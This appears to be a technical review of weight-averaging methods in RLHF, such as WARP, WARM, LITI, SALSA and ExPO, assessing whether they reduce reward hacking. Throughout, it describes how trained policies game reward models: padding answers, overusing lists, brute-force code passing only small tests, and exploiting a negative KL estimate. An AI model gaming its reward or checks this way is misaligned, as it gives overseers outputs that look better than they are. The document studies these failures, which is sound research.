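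Ramé and colleagues checked the policies without relying on the proxy by comparing their answers with those of three open models from Mistral AI. An answer scored 0.5 points if it was judged "slightly better", 1 if "better" and 1.5 if "much better". Worse answers received the corresponding negative scores, and ties received 0. Ramé and colleagues don't say whether people or language models judged the answers, though they cite a paper on language models as judges. The table shows the average scores against two of the three Mistral models and the number of training steps behind each policy.

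| Policy | Total training steps | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma "7B" 1.1 (earlier release) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the EMA anchor | 9,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 18,000 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 46,000 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 56,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 66,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

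If every verdict had been "slightly better" for one side or the other, a score of 0.07 would mean winning 57% of comparisons, and 0.18 would mean winning 68%. The rise from 0.07 to 0.13 is the best evidence that merging improved real quality, because the policies behind both scores trained the same way. The table has no score for ordinary reinforcement learning with the SFT model as the reference, so it doesn't show what the EMA anchor contributed.

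After the third round, the preference scores stopped rising while the proxy reward kept increasing. Mild reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the drops in preference score are only 0.01 or 0.02 points and could easily be noise, since the paper gives neither the number of comparisons nor a margin of error. The gains in proxy reward were also shrinking by then, so there is less divergence between the two measures to explain.

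The benchmark gains may not come from merging. The round 3 policy scored 66.8 on GSM8K, compared with 55.6 for Gemma "7B" 1.1. It also scored 31.0 instead of 25.6 on the harder MATH problems and 57.6 instead of 56.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On two coding benchmarks and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it gained between 3.1 and 6.4 points. But Gemma 1.1 is a separate release, not the same training without merging, so the gains could come from the reward model, the prompts or the length of training. The paper doesn't report scores for the SFT model or for the single run with the EMA anchor, which would have settled much of this.

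Benchmarks with fixed answers mainly measure whether a policy has kept its abilities. A policy can solve more math problems and still pad its chat answers to raise its reward model score.

### Does more reward at the same KL mean less hacking?

The argument for WARP as a defense against hacking has to be roughly that hacking gets worse as a policy moves away from the SFT model, and WARP reaches a given reward at a lower KL from that model. A WARP policy should therefore have hacked less than an ordinary policy with the same reward.

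The first step holds up well within a single training method, as the gold-reward curves of Gao and colleagues illustrate. Ramé and colleagues also note that their reward model is accurate only at low KL. But they treat high KL itself as a sign of hacking. They say the run without a penalty gained reward largely through hacking, and cite its exploding KL as evidence. They are probably right about that run, but KL measures only how much a policy has changed, not whether it got worse.

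Comparing two methods at equal KL is harder, because the one with the higher reward may have hacked more. Suppose that half of the SFT model's answers are correct and, independently, half contain a bulleted list. The reward model gives one point for a correct answer and, mistakenly, two points for a list. A policy that always answers correctly but uses lists half the time has a KL of log 2, or 0.69, from the SFT model and gains half a point of reward. A policy that always uses lists but is correct half the time has the same KL and gains a full point. The second policy is higher on the KL-reward front, but all of its gain comes from hacking.

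At a given KL, the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. It would have looked like an improvement if they had plotted it the way WARP's results are plotted. They dropped it from their other reinforcement learning experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues used PPO, which discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself. They observed that this seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and said they didn't know why. WARP's EMA anchor works in a similar way. Ackermann and colleagues also got higher gold rewards by resetting the reference. Together, these results make it plausible that WARP's first stage reduces hacking.

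There is less reason to expect reward hacking to fall when WARP merges policies than when WARM averages reward models. WARM's reward models make partly different errors, whereas WARP's policies all train against one reward model. If that model overrates lists, every policy is rewarded for writing them, and merging preserves what the policies have in common. Merging cancels the drift specific to each run, much of which raises KL without raising reward. Removing that drift would raise the reward reached at a given KL even if the policies exploited the reward model just as much as before. Merging should weaken an exploit that only one policy has learned, but it is unknown how common such exploits are.

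KL can also stay small when a policy greatly overuses responses that were rare under the SFT model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies planning systems that optimize learned rewards, cites a result by Huang and colleagues that penalizing χ² divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. KL averages the logarithm of π/π_SFT over the policy's responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Suppose the SFT model gives a certain response once in a million times and the policy gives it once in a hundred. This adds only about 0.08 to the KL but about 100 to χ². If the reward model overrates the response by 50 points, the policy gains an average of half a point of false reward while KL barely rises. Unlike a limit on KL, a limit on χ², combined with the reward model's average squared error on SFT responses, limits how much false reward a policy can gain.

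The preference scores provide some of the missing evidence, since they come from outside the reward model. They make it unlikely that WARP's extra reward reflected no real gain in quality. But they don't measure how quality changes with KL, and the paper doesn't report the KL of the policies it compared, so we can't tell from them whether quality would have peaked later or higher than in ordinary training.

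### Longer answers at the same KL

The WARP experiments showed signs of one form of reward hacking, wordiness. In an appendix, Ramé and colleagues report that their policies' answers grew longer as KL rose, and that third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round policies at the same KL.

This is the paper's most direct evidence about a specific hack, and it goes against WARP. It also shows that two policies at equal KL can differ in how much they exploit a known weakness. A likely reason is that every run in every round learns to write more, and changes in the same direction build up fastest over the rounds. Repeated averaging would then filter out random drift and keep the length bias.

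Answer length also complicates the preference scores. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier finding that training a policy only to write longer answers can work about as well as training it on a learned reward model. If the judges preferred longer answers even slightly, part of WARP's rise from 0.13 to 0.18 between the first and third rounds could reflect length rather than quality. Comparing answers of similar length would have tested this.

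As a remedy, Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 points per unit of length, presumably tokens. At that rate, 320 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.16 points, which equals the difference between the rewards at which the two fixed-penalty runs leveled off. This policy's answers became much shorter. Merging it with a policy trained without the penalty reduced the length bias and improved the KL-reward front, which they attribute to the greater diversity of the two policies. The idea is promising because merging policies trained on different rewards could weaken an exploit that only one of the rewards encourages.

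However, the experiment used a single penalized run and checked only length, reward and KL. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length correction in methods that train directly on preference pairs. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not relieve overoptimization, and may have made it worse. A length penalty can also cause other problems. In work by Lamparth and colleagues, it made policies more confident and less accurate.

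### Variety

KL is a better guide to how varied a policy's answers are. Ramé and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and measured their similarity with BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Similarity rose strongly with KL, both during ordinary training and as they moved a policy back towards the SFT model. A method that earns the same reward at a lower KL should therefore keep more variety.

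Zhang and Ba found that adding the moving anchor to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised the share of math problems it solved on the first attempt and the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. The second share often falls when reinforcement learning narrows the range of approaches a model tries. Neither result is much evidence about hacking, since a policy can give 16 quite different answers that are all too long.

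### Seven times the training

Five rounds of WARP took 33,000 steps for each of two policies, or 66,000 in total, compared with 9,000 for one ordinary run. With 128 responses per step, that is about 8.4 million responses instead of 1.2 million. The two policies in each round can train in parallel, so training takes roughly four times as long as an ordinary run. The finished policy takes no more compute to run than any other Gemma "7B".

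Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug", because it lets developers turn more compute into better policies. That is only an advantage if WARP uses the compute better than the alternatives, and the paper doesn't compare them with equal compute.

With the same 66,000 steps, a developer could run ordinary training seven times, each with a different KL penalty strength, and keep the best checkpoint. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) shows what such a comparison might look like. It tests DAR, a method that penalizes distance from a mixture of the current policy and the starting one, and it varies the penalty strength for every method before comparing their fronts of reward against KL. DAR did better on all three datasets, so tuning a fixed penalty doesn't necessarily match its results. But the KL plotted for DAR is a blend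 of two distances, which makes its front hard to compare with the others, and fronts of this kind have the same weakness as WARP's when used as evidence about hacking.

Another alternative is to mix the output probabilities of a trained policy with those of the SFT model at decoding time. This needs no extra training but requires running two models. If it produced the same front as moving the weights back, the benefit of that step would come from blending the two policies' behavior, and averaging weights would just be a way to do that while running only one model.

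Best-of-N sampling needs no reinforcement learning. Khalaf and colleagues tuned it and two variants on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored the responses with a separate gold reward model. When hacking occurred, they could find the setting at which the gold reward peaked. For a softened version of best-of-N, which picks high-scoring responses with higher probability instead of always taking the top one, tuning reached the peak and avoided the decline. A developer would need some trusted measure of quality to find that setting, as they would to choose when to stop WARP.

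A fair test would give each of these methods equal compute and compare the highest control reward each one reached. Ramé and colleagues could have used their largest reward model as the control by training the policies against a smaller one, as in the WARM experiments, though the policies would probably have been weaker.

### Later tests with a gold reward

No published study appears to have tested all three WARP stages against a control reward. Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiment includes a baseline called "WARP", but it isn't such a test, because the experiment rewarded correct answers instead of using a learned model's score, and their description of the baseline doesn't mention merging policies.

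Wolf and colleagues came closer by testing LITI, the step back towards initialization, over repeated training rounds. They started each new round from the last policy, a LITI policy or the original SFT model.

Continuing from the last policy worked worst. It overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. LITI improved steadily from round to round on average, so moving part of the way back helped. But it could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely, and neither method did as well as restarting from the SFT model each round. Both began later rounds at a high KL because the drift from earlier rounds had built up.

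LITI did noticeably better with the larger of the two reward model sizes. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger reward models leave less damage to undo, and that LITI might match restarting with more rounds. WARP used a far larger reward model, and its policies may have stayed in a range with little damage to undo.

In another respect, the test favored LITI more than WARP's own procedure would. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model in every round, so a policy that had learned an exploit could later lose reward for it. WARP keeps the same reward model, so an exploit that earns reward in the first round still earns it in the fifth. But Wolf and colleagues' policies had no EMA anchor or merging, and only a very weak KL penalty, so they probably overoptimized more than WARP's did.

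## What do other averaging methods and released models show?

Several methods resemble parts of WARP but average different things, such as the SFT models, the reference for the KL penalty, or policies trained on different rewards. Some of their experiments evaluated the results with something other than the training reward.

### Moving back towards the SFT model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the alignment tax, which is the loss of abilities in a language model during training from human feedback. They repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt from OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on the ones that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

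They then interpolated between the weights from before and after this training, as LITI does. This gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, low-rank training and penalties on distance in weight space. Replaying pre-training text, even at up to four times the amount of preference data, still did worse than interpolation on two of three benchmarks. The comparison with early stopping supports the case for LITI, but the reward was measured with the same reward model used in training. The benchmarks measured retained abilities, not whether people would prefer the answers.

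Moving some layers back worked better than moving others. Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three groups and found that moving back only the group nearest the input raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. They suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that help with every task.

The full method gives each group its own ratio, chosen to maximize the reward while the average ratio stays fixed. Even these few ratios could overfit. Going from three groups to nine raised the reward at a given average ratio but lowered reading comprehension.

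When the method was applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a released chat model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. A related model's win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. These judgments are separate from the training reward, but the standard error of a win rate near 9% is about one percentage point.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, repeatedly pulls the policy back towards the starting model during training. At regular intervals it replaces the policy with a moving average of the policy's weights, then resets that average to the starting model. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step and resets happen every 100 steps, the starting weights make up 37% of the average at the next reset. WARP's anchor has no such recurring pull towards the SFT model.

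Elastic Reset achieved higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The tests included translation, a film-review sentiment task and a technical chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. Like WARP's KL-reward front, these results don't show whether the policy hacked its reward less.

### Averaging the reference model

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) uses the average of two SFT models as the reference for the KL penalty. The two models were fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, and the policy started from one of them. GPT-4-Turbo compared the resulting policies with policies trained in the ordinary way. The table shows SALSA's win rates, with ties counted as half a win.

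| Base model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

SALSA won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons, and in five the gap was more than two standard errors. These win rates measure quality separately from the training reward, but GPT-4 had also labeled the preference data, so the judge and the reward model could share some biases. The ordinary policies are a weak baseline because they won only 50.4% to 53.7% of comparisons with the SFT models they started from, which left little improvement for reward hacking to undo.

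Penalty strength is more relevant to hacking. Ordinary training worked best at β = 0.2, while SALSA worked best at 0.01, a penalty 20 times weaker. At 0.01, the ordinary policy produced gibberish. The averaged reference may therefore have let the policy move further before breaking down, which was the aim of the method. But Chegini and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with a single response and don't plot quality against KL.

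They also tried keeping the two SFT models separate and penalizing the average of the two KLs. If the models give a response probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

½ KL(π, p₁) + ½ KL(π, p₂) = KL(π, q) + constant, where q ∝ √(p₁p₂)

Because the constant depends on the prompt but not on the policy, this penalty is equivalent to using a prediction ensemble that averages the two models' log-probabilities as the reference. With Mistral, the resulting policy won about 47% and 48% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on two benchmarks, while SALSA won 52% and 54%. These results fit WARM's advantage over a two-model ensemble, but the ensemble's shortfall against ordinary training is within sampling error.

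### Averaging over rounds of training

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, studied repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, which compares the policy in each round with a reference, usually the policy from the previous round. They replaced that reference with an average of the policies so far, using either equal weights or weights learned from preference data.

A three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for three rounds with 10% of the labels swapped, and GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers. The first three columns give win rates against the SFT model, and the last gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4.1-nano's own answers.

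| Reference | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts | Round 3, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% | 23.4% |
| Equal average | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| Learned average | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 38.8% |

With the latest policy as the reference, quality rose and then fell. With either average, it kept rising. This is some of the best evidence that averaging policies can limit overoptimization, because the judge was separate from the training signal. (The study's "gold" reward was not separate, because the same reward model labeled the new preference pairs in each round.)

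Averaging may not explain the whole gain, since an average of past policies is also closer to the starting policy than the latest policy is. In one variant, almost all the learned weight ended up on a single past policy, and the win rate after three rounds was still 63.0%, nearly as good as the equal average. The learned average did considerably better than either, which suggests that combining policies helped when the weights were well chosen.

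The benefit shrank as the labels got worse. With 30% of the labels swapped, the win rate after three rounds was 58.9% with the learned average and 53.2% with ordinary training. With half swapped, the labels no longer indicated which response was better, and neither method clearly beat the SFT model. With 70% swapped, the win rate fell to 46.4% with the learned average and 42.8% without it, so averaging reduced the harm from mostly wrong labels but couldn't recover the right preferences.

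*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses merged checkpoints as a teacher for agents that interpret images and act over many steps. After each update, the method merges the earlier checkpoints and penalizes the policy when its reasoning diverges from the merged model's. The merging method, TIES, discards small weight changes, chooses by vote whether each weight should increase or decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. Plain averaging also worked, though less well.

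One task was a card game in which the agent must build a formula equal to 24. The seven-billion-parameter starting model succeeded 22.0% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 3.5%, as the model's reasoning became repetitive and incoherent. Guidance from GPT-4o raised the success rate to 44.5%, and guidance from merged checkpoints raised it to 53.5%. In a simulated household, guidance from merged checkpoints led to a 15% success rate, close to the 16% with GPT-4o, and training took about half as long.

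The rewards came from the tasks themselves, so these experiments don't test whether averaging protects against an inaccurate reward model. But they do support one explanation for the success of WARP's EMA anchor, which is that averaging a policy over time improves it. Over a training run, Wei and colleagues' merged model was better and more stable than the latest checkpoint.

### When the policy exploits the penalty

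Policies exploited the KL penalty in both SALSA and GTR-Turbo. In SALSA, a strong penalty made responses shrink towards zero length, because an empty response has zero KL. The averaged reference probably makes this more likely, because SALSA's policy starts some distance from its reference and can reduce the penalty immediately by writing less, whereas an ordinary policy starts with a KL of zero.

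In GTR-Turbo, the problem came from estimating KL on sampled text. True KL can't be negative, but the estimate

log π(token) − log π_teacher(token)

is negative whenever the teacher gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. Because the training reward included the negative of this estimate, a negative value became a bonus. The estimate grew more and more negative while the policy moved away from the teacher. Setting negative values to zero fixed the problem. Wei and colleagues describe KL guidance as "almost unhackable", but their own experiment shows that a careless estimate of it can be hacked.

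### Averaging policies trained on different rewards

Ramé and others proposed a different use of averaging in *Rewarded soups* (2023). The developer trains one policy per reward, all from the same pre-trained model with the same settings, then chooses how to mix their weights. For example, a developer with one policy trained for helpfulness and another for brevity could try many balances between the two without further training.

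The aim is to reduce reward misspecification, the gap between the reward and what people want. The researchers argue that model soups can't reduce it because all their runs share one objective, and they report a captioning experiment that supports this. The same argument applies to the main version of WARP, in which every policy trains on the same reward. WARP's side experiment with a length penalty was closer to a rewarded soup.

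Researchers usually judge a rewarded soup by the range of trade-offs it offers between the training rewards, which doesn't measure quality independently of those rewards. Averaging the policies can dilute an error in only one reward, but not an error that the rewards share. The developer also has to know how much weight to give each policy.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mixing on a known exploit. They trained language models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems, with rewards that differed only in the size of the test inputs. The loosest reward used only the smallest tests, so a slow brute-force program could earn full reward, while the strictest used every test. They then evaluated all the policies on full test suites to measure directly whether the programs worked.

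Interpolating from a policy trained on loose tests to one trained on strict tests gradually reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory. The averaged policies showed an intermediate amount of the exploit, as expected if averaging dilutes it in proportion. But removing more of the exploit didn't make the policy solve more problems. More programs gave wrong answers, and the share of hard problems solved barely changed.

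Some programs that ran out of time could have been wrong as well as slow, so the researchers reran them with a time limit 100 times as long. Between 16% and 40% of the programs that had exceeded their limits then passed every test. The researchers reclassified 5% to 32% of the original resource failures as wrong programs, and the trade-off remained.

### Moving further from the start

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* that moving a trained policy even further from the SFT model often improves it, which suggests that drift from the SFT model is not always harmful. Their method, ExPO, continues along the line that LITI uses, with η between 1.1 and 1.5 instead of below 1. They applied it to 12 released models, five trained by reinforcement learning and seven by direct preference optimization. They chose η using a reward model that had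 not been used to train any of them.

All 12 models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 for four of them, before and after extrapolation. The adjusted scores correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 10.2% to 11.1% | 13.2% to 14.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | 26.6% to 29.6% | 25.8% to 26.4% |
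| InternLM2-20B | 36.1% to 46.2% | 24.9% to 27.2% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4% to 23.0% | 21.2% to 25.7% |

Across all 12 models, the average gain was 4.4 percentage points before the benchmark corrected for length and 2.1 after. The researchers warn that extrapolation can amplify a length bias or other misleading features learned in training. The 2.1-point gain is still evidence of better answers, because neither the judge nor the reward model used to choose η had directly supplied the reward for these models, although GPT-4 had labeled the preference data for some of them.

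The disagreement with LITI is especially clear for Zephyr-7B-β. Zheng, Wang and colleagues improved its win rate by moving it further from its SFT model, while Lin and colleagues improved it by moving it back toward that model, with different ratios for different layers. Both used AlpacaEval 2.0 with a GPT-4 judge, but their scores for the original model, 10.2% and 8.1%, differ by more than either improvement. The two results don't establish that both directions are better, because they may reflect noise, different evaluation settings or the layer-specific ratios.

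If a policy has not yet reached its best point, moving forward along the line can improve it, while moving back can make it worse. Suppose true quality along the line is η(3 − η), with the trained policy at η = 1. Quality is 2 at the trained policy and peaks at 2.25 when η = 1.5, while moving back to η = 0.3 lowers it to 0.81. If quality is instead η(1.6 − η), the trained policy has already passed the peak at η = 0.8, and extrapolating to η = 1.5 lowers quality from 0.60 to 0.15. Both curves rise and then fall, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but training stopped before the peak in the first case and after it in the second.

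ExPO's gains suggest that many released policies stopped training before reaching their best performance. Zheng, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalties that keep policies near their SFT models and to noise in the reward signal. Their controlled experiment supports the idea that undertrained policies gain more from extrapolation. Extrapolation raised the length-adjusted win rate from 12.9% to 21.3% for a policy trained on 20% of the preference data, but only from 17.3% to 20.2% for the policy trained on all of it.

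This weakens the case for treating low KL as a goal in itself. Near the SFT model, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so η = 1.5 would multiply it by about 2.25, yet the answers could still improve. This doesn't refute LITI, which is meant for policies trained long enough to drift too far. In WARP, SLERP stretches the averaged change before LITI shortens it.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used extrapolation to move away from an exploit rather than further from the SFT model. They started from the policy trained on strict tests and moved its weights directly away from those of the policy trained on loose tests. On 141 problems that both the strict-test policy and an extrapolated version solved, the extrapolated version's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. Where the original program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

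But again, the number of wrong programs rose as the number of slow ones fell. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat even when the researchers went past either policy by half the distance between them. Further out, the share fell, mostly because the model used up its token limit before producing a valid answer. Moving along this direction in weight space changed correctness as well as speed, so it did not only remove one bad behavior.

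Although the average was flat, the policies solved different problems. For 47.2% of the hard problems, some policies along the line found a solution and others didn't. Sampling programs from five of these policies raised the chance of solving a problem within 250 attempts by 3.3% compared with the best single policy, although the researchers chose the five using the same problems they tested them on. Averaging the weights into one network would lose this variety, much as WARM loses the separate scores of an ensemble.

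### Averaging in released models

Google has used both WARM and WARP in its released Gemma models. The Gemma 2 technical report (2024) describes averaging models from training runs with different settings. The Gemma 3 report (2025) lists improved versions of WARM and WARP among its reinforcement learning methods. The rewards included results from running code, checks of answers to math problems, and scores from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback.

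Neither report compares the finished model with one trained the same way but without averaging. Gemma 3 also differed from its predecessor in its architecture, data and other training methods, so we can't tell from its better benchmark scores what averaging contributed. Google's use of the methods suggests that its developers found them practical at the scale of a released model, but it isn't evidence that the methods reduced reward hacking.

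Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues looked for models to test, they found that developers had released the final weights of many well-known families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not the SFT models behind them. Without the SFT model, outside researchers can't measure a policy's KL from its starting point or move its weights part of the way back.
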